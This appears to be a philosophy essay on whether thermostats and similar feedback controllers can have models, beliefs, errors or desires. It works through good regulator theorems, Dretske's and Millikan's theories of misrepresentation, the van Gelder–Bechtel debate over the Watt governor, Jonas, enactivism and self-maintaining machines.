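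Wentworth shows that a regulator must contain a model of the system if it has to make optimal decisions, if later information can pose enough different problems, and if it stores as little as possible. What it stores must then be equivalent to the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the system's states. For example, a hotel's night porter might watch the weather and leave a note for the morning staff. If their only decision is whether to turn on the heating, the porter can write just "yes" or "no". If guests might ask for anything from a taxi to a walking route, and the staff must always make the best choice, the note has to contain everything the porter learned that could matter.

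Wentworth's version measures success by expected utility, and he wasn't sure whether the part about imperfect information also held for entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves a version that does. It matters more here that the thermostat never has more than one problem to solve. It stores one bit, like the porter's shorter note, and his argument gives no reason to think that this bit is a model of the room.

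### A belief for every good regulator

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, including thermostats. They do so by redefining what it means to have a model. In their sense, a regulator has one if an observer can interpret its states as beliefs about its environment, and if those beliefs change reasonably as the regulator acts and receives readings.

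They describe the controller as a machine with a set of internal states. Each state x determines an action r(x), and when a reading s arrives, the machine moves to a new state u(x, s). The environment is another machine, which takes the controller's action, moves to a new state, and produces the next reading. For our thermostat, the internal states are "on" and "off", and the environment's state is the room temperature. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and each step lasts a minute. The thermostat switches at 19 and 21 °C, as before.

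The observer then chooses a *good set*, which contains all the acceptable combinations of controller state and environment state. For example, she might accept any temperature from 18 to 22 °C, whether or not the heat is on. A *regulating set* is a non-empty part of the good set that the controller and environment never leave once they are in it. If there is at least one regulating set, the controller is a good regulator.

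One regulating set for the thermostat contains every temperature from 18 to 21 °C with the heat on, and every temperature from 19 to 22 °C with the heat off. With the heat on, the room warms by a few hundredths of a degree each minute, so when the reading passes 21 and the thermostat turns the heat off, the room is only just above 21, well inside the range for "off". With the heat off, the room cools until the reading drops just below 19 and the thermostat turns the heat on, which is inside the range for "on". So the room and the thermostat can never leave the set.

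Virgo and colleagues read the beliefs directly from the regulating set R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

When the controller is in state x, it counts as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. So when the heat is on, the thermostat counts as believing that the room is between 18 and 21 °C, and when the heat is off, that it is between 19 and 22 °C. The first belief differs from McCarthy's "The room is too cold" because the first belief is still true at 20.9 °C.

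These beliefs have to change sensibly with each reading. Suppose the heat is on and the reading is 19.5 °C. A careful reasoner would conclude that the room is at 19.5 °C, but the thermostat stays in the same state, so it still believes only that the temperature is between 18 and 21 °C. Virgo and colleagues allow this because they let a believer forget. Its new belief may be vaguer than the evidence warrants, as long as it doesn't rule out anything that the old belief and the reading leave possible.

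Their theorem states that a controller is a good regulator if and only if its beliefs, read off in this way, change consistently and always imply that its goal is being met. At least one of its states must also have a belief that is true in some state of the environment. The beliefs come from the regulating set and the goal comes from the good set. The proof is easy because, as they explain, the beliefs and goals are these two sets "in disguise". The theorem translates facts about which temperatures go with which states into the language of belief, which is always possible.

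It is not the only translation, because there are usually many regulating sets. All three of these work for the same thermostat, in the same room, with the same good set:

| Regulating set | Belief when the heat is on | Belief when the heat is off |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 18 to 21.97 °C | 18.03 to 22 °C |
| The one above | 18 to 21 °C | 19 to 22 °C |
| Narrower | 18.9 to 21 °C | 19 to 21.1 °C |

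With the largest set, the thermostat believes almost the same thing whether the heat is on or off, and little more than that its goal is being met. With the narrower set, it has a fairly good idea of where the room is in its cycle. The thermostat itself is the same in every row. Virgo and colleagues make the same point in general terms, saying that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent.

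Virgo and colleagues also discuss a doorstop. It has only one state, so it always counts as believing the same thing, namely whatever must be true of its surroundings for it to do its job. They call this interpretation trivial and doubt that we should take it seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who gradually eliminates suspects, and the beliefs attributed to her would reflect what she has really found out. They don't offer a measure of how trivial an interpretation is. The thermostat's interpretation is a little less trivial than the doorstop's, since the thermostat has two possible beliefs.

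A timer does even better by this standard, despite having no sensor. Suppose the timer has one state for each minute of a two-hour cycle and the outside temperature is always 0 °C. If it starts at the right moment, the room goes back and forth between about 19 and 21 °C, with exactly one temperature for each minute of the cycle. These pairs of minutes and temperatures form a regulating set, so the timer counts as a good regulator. An observer can interpret the timer as being certain of the room's exact temperature at every step, and the thermostat as having vaguer beliefs even though it measures the temperature.

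This is a problem for using the theorem to support the sufficiency claim. The timer doesn't measure the effects of its actions, so the attributed beliefs can't depend on feedback. Feedback lets the thermostat keep working when the weather changes, while the timer stops being a good regulator in colder weather. This difference is useful, but we can describe it fully in terms of temperatures.

The theorem also leaves open what a controller's beliefs are about. Virgo and colleagues point out that an observer can interpret a controller as having beliefs about any environment it would regulate if placed there, even if it is currently somewhere else. So Dennett's controller, which would work equally well in a room or a water tank, can count as having beliefs about the tank while it hangs on the wall of the room.

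However, an observer can't make every description fit. Anyone who chooses 19.5 to 20.5 °C as the good set will find that our thermostat has no regulating set, because with the heat off it always lets the room fall to 19 °C before it responds. Likewise, once someone has fixed the list of goals and the weights in *Agents and Devices*, they determine the resulting probability. The tests objectively measure how well an observer's chosen description fits what a system does. But a good fit doesn't show that the system has the beliefs in the description, because a timer with no sensor can fit a description that includes beliefs about the room's temperature better than a thermostat does.

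## Can a thermostat be mistaken?

Ahmed was mistaken when he decided that the office was too cold to work in. He felt cold because he had a fever. The fever also made him shiver, but the shivering wasn't mistaken, because it wasn't a judgement about the office. An opinion must be capable of being wrong, as Ahmed's judgement was. If a thermostat's states are all like his shivering, it has no opinions, however well its behaviour fits the beliefs someone attributes to it.

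Adams and Maher open an essay on the philosopher John Haugeland by distinguishing recognition from response. If Tom waves to a stranger because he takes her for his sister, he has misrecognized her, "whereas a response is just whatever response it is to whatever is there". We can also treat any response as a response to several things. Tom's wave was a response to a woman, a red coat and a pattern of light on his retina. He got something wrong only because he meant to greet his sister.

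According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a theory of mental representation must explain why we can evaluate representations as correct or mistaken. Ruth Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, traces the idea to Brentano, who thought the mind's special capacity was to be directed at things that don't exist. She concludes that explaining how misrepresentation can occur should be central to any such theory.

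### The candle

The child in McCarthy's example fools a thermostat by holding a candle under it. Suppose that the room is at 20 °C when she starts, that it is 0 °C outside, and that the candle keeps the metal strip at 30 °C. The heating stays off, and after three hours the room has cooled to about 15 °C, but the thermostat is still in the state that McCarthy pairs with "The room is too hot".

If the thermostat's state means that the room is hot, the thermostat is badly wrong. If it means that the strip is hot, the thermostat is right, because the strip is at 30 °C and has bent as far as it should. The state might also mean that either the room is hot or something else is heating the strip. That is true too, and it would be true in nearly every case that anyone might call a mistake. We therefore can't tell whether the thermostat has made an error until we know what its state means.

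We could say that it is about the room because thermostats are for heating rooms, but that purpose, as before, is the owner's.

### Dretske: indicators with a job

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain how a purely physical state could be wrong. His paper "Misrepresentation" (1986) starts from natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire. Natural meaning can't be false. If the smoke came from a machine at a concert, it never meant fire. As Feser (2010) explains, Dretske applies this to a faulty doorbell. If the bell rings when nobody has pushed the button, the ringing doesn't naturally mean that somebody has. We count it as a false signal because the bell's function is to signal that someone is at the button, and it keeps that function when the wiring goes wrong. Dretske calls meaning that comes from a thing's function *functional meaning*.

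In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske uses "indication" for the natural relation between states. One state indicates another only if the first would not have occurred without the second. *Building Belief* (Stich 1990) points out that this definition rules out false indication. An indicator can misrepresent only if its function is to indicate something.

Dretske's example of an indicator with a function is the metal strip in a thermostat. The strip's bend normally indicates the room's temperature, which is why designers make the strip part of the heating switch. While the candle is burning, the bend no longer indicates that temperature, but indicating it is still the strip's function. So on Dretske's account the thermostat misrepresents the room's temperature.

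The thermostat fails by its designer's standard. If the factory had sold the same device to detect flames near the wall, the same bend would have been a correct signal. The bend has derived content, which means that it represents something only because designers or users gave it that meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the percent sign and the red octagon at a road junction as examples. Thoughts can't all get their content this way, because people need to have thoughts before they can agree on what a sign means.

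Dretske thinks that learning can give an indicator a job without any designer. Suppose a rat is in a box where pressing a bar produces food only when a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain indicates that the light is on. At first this state doesn't affect whether the rat presses the bar, but after training it causes pressing. Dretske says it does so *because* it indicates the light. Learning has recruited the state for what it indicates, much as the designer recruited the strip. Stich reports that for Dretske the rat now has a belief, or at least a proto-belief. If a reflection later puts the rat in the same state while the light is off, the rat has made an error that doesn't depend on an engineer's wishes.

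It is much harder to say what the error is about. Stich lists some of what the rat's state indicates: that the light is on, that the experimenter has closed a switch, that pressing the bar will produce a piece of Rat Chow, and that it will produce food. He can't see how the idea of a function picks out one of these. A thermostat doesn't raise this problem, because we can look up what the strip is for in the manual. So the thermostat's content is fairly definite, but it comes from us, unlike the rat's.

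Stich also doubts that there is always a fact about what a state indicates. In an example he takes from Dretske, birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies because they taste foul, and viceroys are assumed to look like monarchs but taste fine. The bird's inner state indicates a monarch where there are no viceroys, but only a monarch or a viceroy where viceroys are common. Where viceroys are rare, Stich sees no principled way to choose between these two readings, and so no way to tell whether a bird that avoids a viceroy has made a mistake. Candles raise the same difficulty for the thermostat. One prank in forty years doesn't stop the strip from indicating the room's temperature, but if somebody lit a candle below it most evenings, the strip would indicate only that the room was warm or the candle was lit.

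Dretske knew that the candle problem also arises where there are no designers. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, following the field takes them into deeper water, away from the oxygen that would kill them. If someone holds a bar magnet in the wrong place, the bacteria swim up and die. We could say either that their magnets misrepresented where the safe water was or that the magnets correctly registered the field around them.

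Dretske's solution in 1986 was to look for more complicated systems. If an animal goes into the same state whether it smells a predator or hears one, the state isn't simply about the smell. It could still be about "this smell or that sound", but an animal that learns may later add other cues, such as footprints. The predator is the only thing the state means throughout. *Naturalizing Semantics*, a paper on Dretske and Fodor, argues that this appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible. One reason to agree is that the list of cues is fixed at any given time, and the state still correctly indicates that one of them is present.

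### Millikan: the user of the signal

Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to get representation by combining correlation with function fails but points towards a better theory. Millikan's theory doesn't require correlation. She defines the *proper function* of a type of thing, roughly, as what it has done that explains why it keeps being reproduced. A thing can have a proper function that it rarely performs. For example, people blink by reflex when something comes near their eyes. Usually nothing would have gone in, but the reflex has survived because it keeps out enough dirt.

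A signal can therefore represent something even if it is usually wrong. DeLancey's *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* mentions very cautious warning signals as one of Millikan's examples. Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* illustrates Millikan's view with an instrument built to detect radiation leaks. Even if no leak ever occurs and every alarm is false, the alarms still represent leaks.

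What the signal is about depends instead on the mechanism that uses it. Millikan's belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help keep her dry in the normal way only if an umbrella is there, so that is what the belief's truth requires. In a thermostat, that mechanism is the heater, and its job is to warm cold rooms. If a draught inside the wall cools the strip while the room is at 24 °C, the heater comes on and does no good. The heater can do its job only if the room is cold, and the strip's temperature is only a means of detecting that. On this account, the signal is about the room, and the candle causes an error.

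This is a better reason than the wording of a manual for taking the signal to be about the room. But the same reasoning may imply that the signal is about cold people, since warming a cold room does no good if nobody is there. If so, a thermostat that kept an empty house at 20 °C would be in error all day, which isn't how owners usually describe it.

Millikan has a category for signals as simple as the thermostat's, which she calls *pushmi-pullyu representations* after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. She borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which the same grocery list can have either direction of fit, depending on whether it lists what to buy or what someone has bought. A hen's food call has both directions at once. It directs the chicks, because its function is to bring them to where she is calling to eat, and it also describes that place,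 because the call can only serve its function if there is food there. The call presumably leads the chicks straight to the action, without their having to combine a belief about food with a desire to eat and work out what to do.

A thermostat's signal to the heater both describes the room as too cold and directs the heater to come on, with no reasoning in between. The signal can fail in two ways. If an ice pack on the thermostat's temperature-sensing strip makes it signal for heat in a warm room, the description is false, even though the heater comes on as directed. If the room is cold but the heater has run out of oil, the description is true and the instruction has no effect.

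We might not learn much from finding that the signal has this form. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations both describe and direct, the core claims of theories like Millikan's imply that all representations do. A geologist's belief about the age of a rock would then belong to the same category as the thermostat's signal, and we couldn't use the category to explain how the two differ.

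The signal would also need a history. Hens have kept calling because chicks that came when called were better fed. Thermostats have been copied too, since factories went on making designs that kept rooms warm. Millikan also applies proper functions to words, and a word keeps its public function even when a liar uses it. A thermostat, too, would keep its function if its owner used it as a paperweight, so what it represents doesn't depend on what any one person wants from it.

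Selection by people can't be enough to make content derived. Factories copied thermostats only for what they do for people, but breeders likewise chose sheepdogs for what they do for shepherds, and nobody concludes that a sheepdog sees sheep only on the shepherd's behalf. A more relevant difference is that a sheepdog's eyes also help the dog eat and stay out of danger, while no part of a thermostat does anything comparable for the thermostat.

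### Does the Watt governor represent anything?

Dretske and Millikan both hold that the bend of a thermostat's strip stands for something else. The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1995) denied that any part of a very similar device, James Watt's centrifugal governor, stands for something else. The governor keeps a steam engine at a constant speed. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. As the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

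Van Gelder contrasts Watt's governor with an imaginary one that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how much to change the steam pressure, adjusts the valve and starts again. Watt's governor does the same job without any of these steps. Van Gelder thinks human cognition may be more like Watt's governor, and that it is a mistake to say the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed.

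Van Gelder argues that the Watt governor doesn't use representations, partly because standard explanations of it never mention them. Bechtel replies that the word doesn't matter if the explanation still relies on one thing standing in for another. The speed of the flywheel can't move a valve directly, so Watt added arms that turn the speed into an angle, which a mechanical linkage can use. Van Gelder also objects that a correlation between angle and speed isn't enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, but says that the valve's use of the angle supplies what is missing.

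Van Gelder also denies that the governor's arm angle and the engine's speed are properly correlated. The angle lags behind the speed unless the engine is running steadily, and it moves the valve even while it lags. Bechtel answers that a representation can be late and partly wrong. A thermostat's strip also lags. If it is three minutes behind the air in a room that warms by 2 degrees an hour, it stays 0.1 degrees behind. On Bechtel's view, this would be a small misrepresentation that lasts as long as the heating is on. An engineer would probably call it an error only if it exceeded the tolerance that she or a customer had specified.

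Van Gelder considers another argument the deepest. The angle and the speed determine each other at every moment, and he thinks "representation" is too crude a word for their relationship. But a thing can surely stand in for something it also affects. A ship's officer marks the ship's position on a chart and steers by the mark, which changes the next position he marks.

Tonneau suggests that van Gelder and Bechtel disagree mainly because they have different conceptions of representation. That seems right. Van Gelder asks whether describing the governor in terms of representations explains anything that a description of its motion leaves out. Equations for the angle and speed predict the motion without treating either as a sign of the other. Bechtel asks why the governor has arms at all, and the answer is that Watt needed a stand-in for the speed. His argument gives the arms a content that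 can be wrong, but it relies on Watt's purpose, so it doesn't show that being a feedback loop is enough. If van Gelder is right, even a loop that works very well may contain nothing that could be mistaken. (The regulator theorems don't rule this out, because they call far too many things models.)

### Fodor: shirts and light

The philosopher Jerry Fodor wanted to explain human behaviour by mental representations. His critics objected that he would then have no good reason to deny that much simpler organisms have them too. Fodor agreed that this would be a disaster, since even paper clips might then have them. In "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), he looks for a principled way to distinguish things that have mental representations from things that don't.

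A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can respond to light. Fodor calls light intensity a *nomic* property, one that figures in scientific laws, so a law can connect it directly to the paramecium's response. People also respond to properties that are not nomic. Maria can notice that a shirt is crumpled, but no law of nature connects crumpled shirts, as such, with anything in her eyes. Laws connect her eyes with the light that the shirt reflects, and she has to infer from that light that the shirt is crumpled. For Fodor, this inference is what requires mental representation.

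The thermostat is on the same side of this line as the paramecium. Temperature is a clear example of a nomic property, and a law connects the strip's temperature with how far it bends. When the candle is burning, the thermostat responds to the heat in the strip but draws no conclusion about the room. So on Fodor's view, the candle doesn't produce a mistaken belief.

It is less clear that the line excludes all simple machines. A library gate beeps when someone carries out a book that nobody has checked out. Being checked out is not a property described by physics, and the gate responds to a magnetic strip that the librarian is supposed to switch off at checkout. Fodor could say that the gate really responds to magnetism, not the book's status. But by the same reasoning, Maria really responds to reflected light. He needs to explain why her case involves a further step and the gate's doesn't,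 without just saying that she has a mind.

Following Tyler Burge, de Sá Pereira argues that Dretske trivializes representation by extending it to bacteria. Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, argues that we can explain many self-contained processes, including early stages of human perception, without mentioning what any state is about. We need content to explain states that can be revised in light of almost anything else. Ahmed might revise his opinion about the office because of a thermometer, a colleague's remark or the memory of a bad night, whereas only the strip can change the thermostat's state. Knoll's argument leaves open whether a state could have content that explains nothing.

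### Three thermostats

These accounts give different results for a factory thermostat, an identical thermostat that formed by accident, and a thermostat that learns its own settings. Suppose lightning strikes a pile of scrap beside an empty hut and fuses some of it into an exact copy of the factory thermostat, already wired to the hut's heater. It keeps the hut between 19 and 21 °C all winter. If the wind blows a burning branch against the wall below the thermostat, its strip bends and the heating goes off, as happened with the candle.

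On Millikan's account this is not an error, because a thing's proper function depends on its history and not merely on what it can do now, and the accidental thermostat has no relevant history. Dretske's account gives the same result, because neither a designer nor learning gave the strip a function. If a hiker moves in and relies on the thermostat to keep the pipes from freezing, she gives it a function. The next burning branch will then cause an error, although nothing inside the thermostat has changed.

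Philosophers usually discuss the human version of this case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person. According to *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, critics use him against theories that make content depend on selection, because he has neither ancestors nor a learning history. Those theories imply that he would have no thoughts when he first walked into town and asked for his keys, which is hard to believe. The accidental thermostat is a much weaker counterexample, because few people have a strong intuition that it must be wrong about the hut.

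The accidental thermostat is still a complete feedback loop. If Dretske or Millikan is right, it has no state that could be true or false, so a feedback loop isn't enough for belief. Someone who thinks it is enough could reject their appeal to history and say that a state is about whatever the loop keeps steady. But the loop keeps the bend of the strip steady, and it registers that bend correctly despite the branch. Without the history, the defender loses the reason for calling the branch a source of error.

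The learning thermostat starts without a schedule. It has a temperature sensor, a microphone, and two buttons marked "warmer" and "cooler". Its program changes the settings so that people press the buttons less often. After a few weeks of people coming down to breakfast cold and pressing "warmer", it turns on the heating whenever the stairs creak. One night a cat comes down the stairs, and the heating comes on while everybody is asleep.

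On Dretske's account, this error breaks a standard that the device acquired through learning. Nobody at the factory knew that the stairs creaked or that a creak meant someone was up. The factory did decide that the program should reduce button presses, but that doesn't by itself make the standard somebody else's, since the rat didn't decide that food would be its reward either. Stich's difficulty remains, because the creak indicates that someone is up, that someone will soon press "warmer", and that there is weight on the stairs. When the cat causes the creak, only the third is true.

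| Account | Factory thermostat with candle | Accidental thermostat with branch | Learning thermostat with cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Errs: designers gave the strip its job | Cannot err | Errs: learning gave the creak its job |
| Millikan | Errs: factories copied the design because it warmed rooms | Cannot err | Errs, if its learning counts as selection |
| Fodor | No mental representation to be wrong | No mental representation to be wrong | Errs only if it represents someone being up, and not just a noise |
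| Bechtel | Errs: the switch uses the bend as its makers intended | Cannot err, if function requires selection or design | Errs, if the heating control uses the creak for what it indicates |
| Van Gelder | Nothing to be wrong, if its motion explains it fully | Nothing to be wrong, for the same reason | Depends on whether representations help to explain the learning |
| Whose standard an error would break | The makers' and buyers' | Nobody's, until someone relies on it | One that it learned, although its makers chose the reward |

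A sensor that is always wrong affects the two thermostats differently. Suppose the strips in the factory and learning thermostats both read 3 degrees too high. The factory thermostat is always in error, because its dial is set to 20 and the room is at 17. The learning thermostat has no dial and learns to keep the reading at 23, which is when people stop pressing the buttons, so it is hard to see what it has got wrong. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a similar problem about people for the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. If nothing is really coloured, our experiences of colour are all wrong in the same way, and she argues that these theories have difficulty allowing for that.

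The learning thermostat can also correct itself. If the cat makes the stairs creak every night and people keep getting up too hot and pressing "cooler", the program will stop treating creaks at night as a reason to turn on the heating. This is more like Ahmed changing his mind than anything the factory thermostat does, which would respond to a thousandth candle exactly as it did to the first. But the learning thermostat relies on the buttons to detect its mistakes, and a child who pressed "warmer" for fun could mislead it about those too.

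## Can anything matter to a thermostat, or feel like something to it?

When a child presses "warmer" for fun, the learning thermostat overheats the house and everyone in it has a bad night. It is harder to say whether anything has gone badly for the thermostat. Someone who says the house is too hot usually believes it is hot and also minds the heat. Minding can mean wanting the house to be cooler, being harmed by the heat, or feeling uncomfortable. These tend to go together in people, but a thermostat might come closer to one than to the others.

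### Is a disposition to act enough for wanting?

In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) groups scientifically minded theories of desire by whether they treat leading to action, involving pleasure, or opening us to learning from rewards as essential to it.

The action-based theory is the most widely held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It starts from Anscombe's remark that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get. But Janet may crave a yellow mango when she has none and isn't willing to go shopping, so the theory usually says that a desire *disposes* its owner to act. Robert Stalnaker gave a well-known version in 1984, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote when they ask whether things can go well or badly for artificial systems. It defines desire and belief together:

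- Someone desires that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make P true, supposing that her beliefs are true.
- She believes that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires, supposing that P and her other beliefs are true.

A thermostat comes very close to meeting this definition. Let P be the proposition that the room is between 19 and 21 °C. Below 19 °C the thermostat turns on the heating, which tends to make P true if the room is in fact too cold. The definition also covers the case of the candle under the thermostat. The heating goes off, which would tend to make P true if the room were as hot as the strip.

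However, because each half of the definition relies on the other, a perverse pair of attitudes fits just as well. Suppose the thermostat wants the room to be as far from 20 °C as possible, and believes that heaters cool rooms and that rooms warm up without them. It would then turn the heater on below 19 °C to make the room even colder, and off above 21 °C to make it even hotter. Nothing the thermostat does counts against this description. If we said the same of Maria, other things she does could count against it, such as putting on a jumper, closing the window or warming her hands on the radiator.

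Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example, a program with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town, is much more complex than a thermostat. The program invites every resident, asks what they would like to do, and works their answers into the plan. Little apart from the party connects these conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that, on theories like Stalnaker's, much simpler learning programs would also have beliefs.

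Even a clear disposition to act may not be the kind of desire that matters to anyone. Warren Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he saw was off. He would switch on radios much as the thermostat switches on the heating. Chris Heathwood distinguishes this kind of disposition from genuine attraction, and argues that only genuine attraction affects how well someone's life goes.

It is less clear what genuine attraction consists of. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is attracted to an action when it arrives at the action by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. This excludes addiction and rote habit, and a thermostat's switching is entirely rote. But an agent doesn't reason its way to its most basic goals, so the suggestion doesn't explain why those goals attract it.

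### Rewards and pleasures

Dretske and Schroeder both defend theories that connect desire with reward. For Dretske, a desire for food is a state in which getting food strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. The factory thermostat has no such state. It keeps switching at 19 and 21 °C no matter how often it warms the room.

The learning thermostat is a better candidate, but its want would be an odd one. Its reward is fewer button presses, so if it wants anything, it wants people to leave its buttons alone. It would get this just as well if the household moved out or somebody broke the buttons.

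If reward theories are right, correcting errors isn't enough for desire, because a device can correct errors indefinitely without learning from them. But these theories may be too strict, since a person who lost the ability to learn from rewards could presumably still want a glass of water.

On the hedonic theory, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, someone wants something to be true only if she is disposed to take pleasure when it seems true. A thermostat that feels nothing would therefore have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that desire depends on pleasure, since they can imagine someone who acts out of duty and takes no pleasure in it. They also think we could learn that visiting aliens had desires while still wondering whether they were conscious.

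Some philosophers instead define pleasure in terms of desire. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Schroeder holds that to feel pleasure is to represent one's desires as better satisfied overall than before. Many thermostats could easily record that the error has shrunk from 2 degrees to 1. On Schroeder's theory, this would bring the thermostat closer to pleasure only if it already had a desire that the smaller error helped satisfy.

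*Pleasure and Desire*, a post on a philosophy blog, argues that pleasure represents adaptive value and can be unconscious, as when parts of the brain receive signals from the gut about sugar and fat. If this is right, a state can be an evaluation without being felt. But sugar has adaptive value for an animal because it helps keep the animal alive, and a thermostat isn't alive.

Suppose the room is at 15 °C and the dial is at 20 °C. We can remove the difference by heating the room or by turning the dial down to 15 °C. If we treat the dial setting as what the thermostat wants, and getting what it wants is all that counts, the two are equally good for it. But a drug that stopped a climber stranded in the snow from wanting to be warm wouldn't save her, because the cold is bad for her whatever she wants.

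### Jonas: serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas made this kind of need central to his 1953 essay "A Critique of Cybernetics". The cyberneticians had explained purpose as feedback, and Jonas accused them of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the purpose of the navy that fires it. Feedback helps it serve that purpose better but doesn't give it a purpose of its own.

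Jonas argued that connecting a sensor to a motor leaves out why an animal pursues anything. A fox chases a rabbit because it is hungry, and it gets hungry because it has to keep taking in new material to stay alive. A thermostat in a drawer is still a thermostat, but a fox that stops breathing and digesting soon stops being a fox. Jonas thought this was why living things are concerned with what happens to them. (A few organisms make the contrast less sharp. A dried-out tardigrade, for example, can suspend almost all its activity for years and then revive.)

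Something can serve its owner's purposes and still have its own, as a sheepdog does. Jonas points out that the thermostat serves its owner, but he also has to show that it needs nothing for itself. This is easy to show for an ordinary wall thermostat but harder for some that an engineer could build.

### The enactive account

Writers in the *enactive* tradition, who see the mind as arising from the activity of living things, have tried to say when a standard belongs to a system itself. They start from self-production, or *autopoiesis*. A cell's chemical reactions make the membrane and enzymes that keep those reactions going. Some conditions allow this process to continue and others end it, so some are better for the cell than others, even though nobody set a target for it as someone does for a thermostat.

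In "Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency" (2005), Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that self-production alone gives only an all-or-nothing standard, because a cell could carry on unchanged until it fell apart. He added *adaptivity*, the ability to distinguish changes that lead towards the limit of survival from those that lead away from it, and to act accordingly. A battery at 60% that loses 20 points an hour will be flat in 3 hours, while one at 30% that loses 2 points an hour will last 15. An adaptive system would respond to how fast and in which direction the charge is changing, as well as to how much remains.

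Evan Thompson's example in *Mind in Life* (2007) is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Sugar has the same chemistry whether or not anything eats it, but it is food only in relation to an organism that can live on it. The bacterium steers by comparing how much sugar there is now with how much there was a moment ago, so its steering is a feedback loop too. On the enactive account, the bacterium differs from a thermostat because its survival depends on the loop, and it starves if it steers badly. When a thermostat's strip gets stuck, the people in the room get cold, but the thermostat is otherwise unaffected.

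Suppose an engineer builds a thermostat that powers and repairs itself. It charges its battery from the warmth of a radiator, and a small arm makes new electrical contacts as the old ones wear out. It also turns on the heating early if its charge is dropping fast. If the room stays below 5 °C, the battery fails, the arm stops, and the device slowly corrodes beyond repair.

This thermostat needs a warm room, but not specifically one at 20 °C, which is the owner's choice. If he fixes the dial at 2 °C and disables early heating before going away for the winter, the thermostat will ruin itself by keeping to that setting. On the enactive account, we can call this bad for the thermostat even though the room is at the set temperature. So the set point isn't the thermostat's own standard, if it has one.

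A sceptic can object that self-maintenance is only more feedback. The new device has one loop each for the room, the battery and the contacts. If keeping a room at 20 °C doesn't make anything matter to a device, why should keeping its battery above 10% do so? The pilot light in many old gas boilers is a simple loop that keeps itself going. The flame heats a thermocouple, which produces a current that holds open the valve feeding gas to the flame. A strong draught can put the flame out for good, but hardly anyone thinks that would be bad for the flame.

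Di Paolo could answer that the flame doesn't make its own valve or act differently when it is about to go out, while the self-repairing thermostat does both to at least some degree. But this only adds to the description of what the system does. It doesn't explain why any of it should matter to the system, which is what the sceptic wanted to know. Jonas answered that we recognize life because we are alive ourselves and know what it is to need something. His answer is persuasive for foxes and less persuasive for bacteria, and it doesn't help with the thermostat.

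Neither side of this argument supports the sufficiency claim. If the enactive account is right, a loop must help keep its own system in existence, which an ordinary thermostat's loop doesn't do. If the sceptic is right, even that isn't enough. Having a standard is also not the same as having a welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that growing is in a sense good for plants, but deny that plants have the kind of wellbeing we would have to consider in moral decisions.

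### Machines that can get hurt

In "Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines" (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio pointed out that people who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals often don't ask whose goals they are. They proposed building a machine with the goal of preserving itself and a body made of soft, vulnerable materials, with sensors throughout to register damage. They hoped such a machine would have some equivalent of feelings and might come to care about what it did.

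In *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, the philosopher Wilson (2018) lists the features that Damasio regards as the blueprint for a conscious mind: a boundary, an internal structure, a way of regulating internal states, and a narrow range within which those states vary. An ordinary thermostat is far from matching this blueprint. It has a case and internal parts, but the temperature it regulates is mostly that of something else.

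We couldn't tell from a soft robot's behaviour alone whether it had anything to lose. If an engineer ran the same program in a steel robot and fed it false reports of damage, the steel robot would protect itself in the same way, although nothing was damaging it. On the enactive account, only the soft robot would have a real stake in what happened.

In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Khadangi (2026) sets a related condition for being a candidate for consciousness. A continuing physical process has to inherit the consequences of the distinctions it makes rather than pass them on to something else. A thermostat inherits a little, since turning the heat on at 19 °C commits it to heating until 21 °C. But when it gets the temperature wrong, nearly all the consequences fall on the people in the room. Khadangi also conjectures that meeting the condition is enough for a minimal kind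 of experience, but presents the experiments as tests of the condition, not the conjecture.

### Anderson: does belief depend on moral status?

Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, argues that only a *moral patient*, something that deserves moral concern, can have beliefs. We would then have to ask whether we owe a machine anything before deciding whether it has beliefs, though the opposite order may seem more natural. On his view, a dog that walks to its dish may believe there is food in it. A thermostat carries the information that the room is at 70 °F but doesn't believe it, because it isn't a moral patient.

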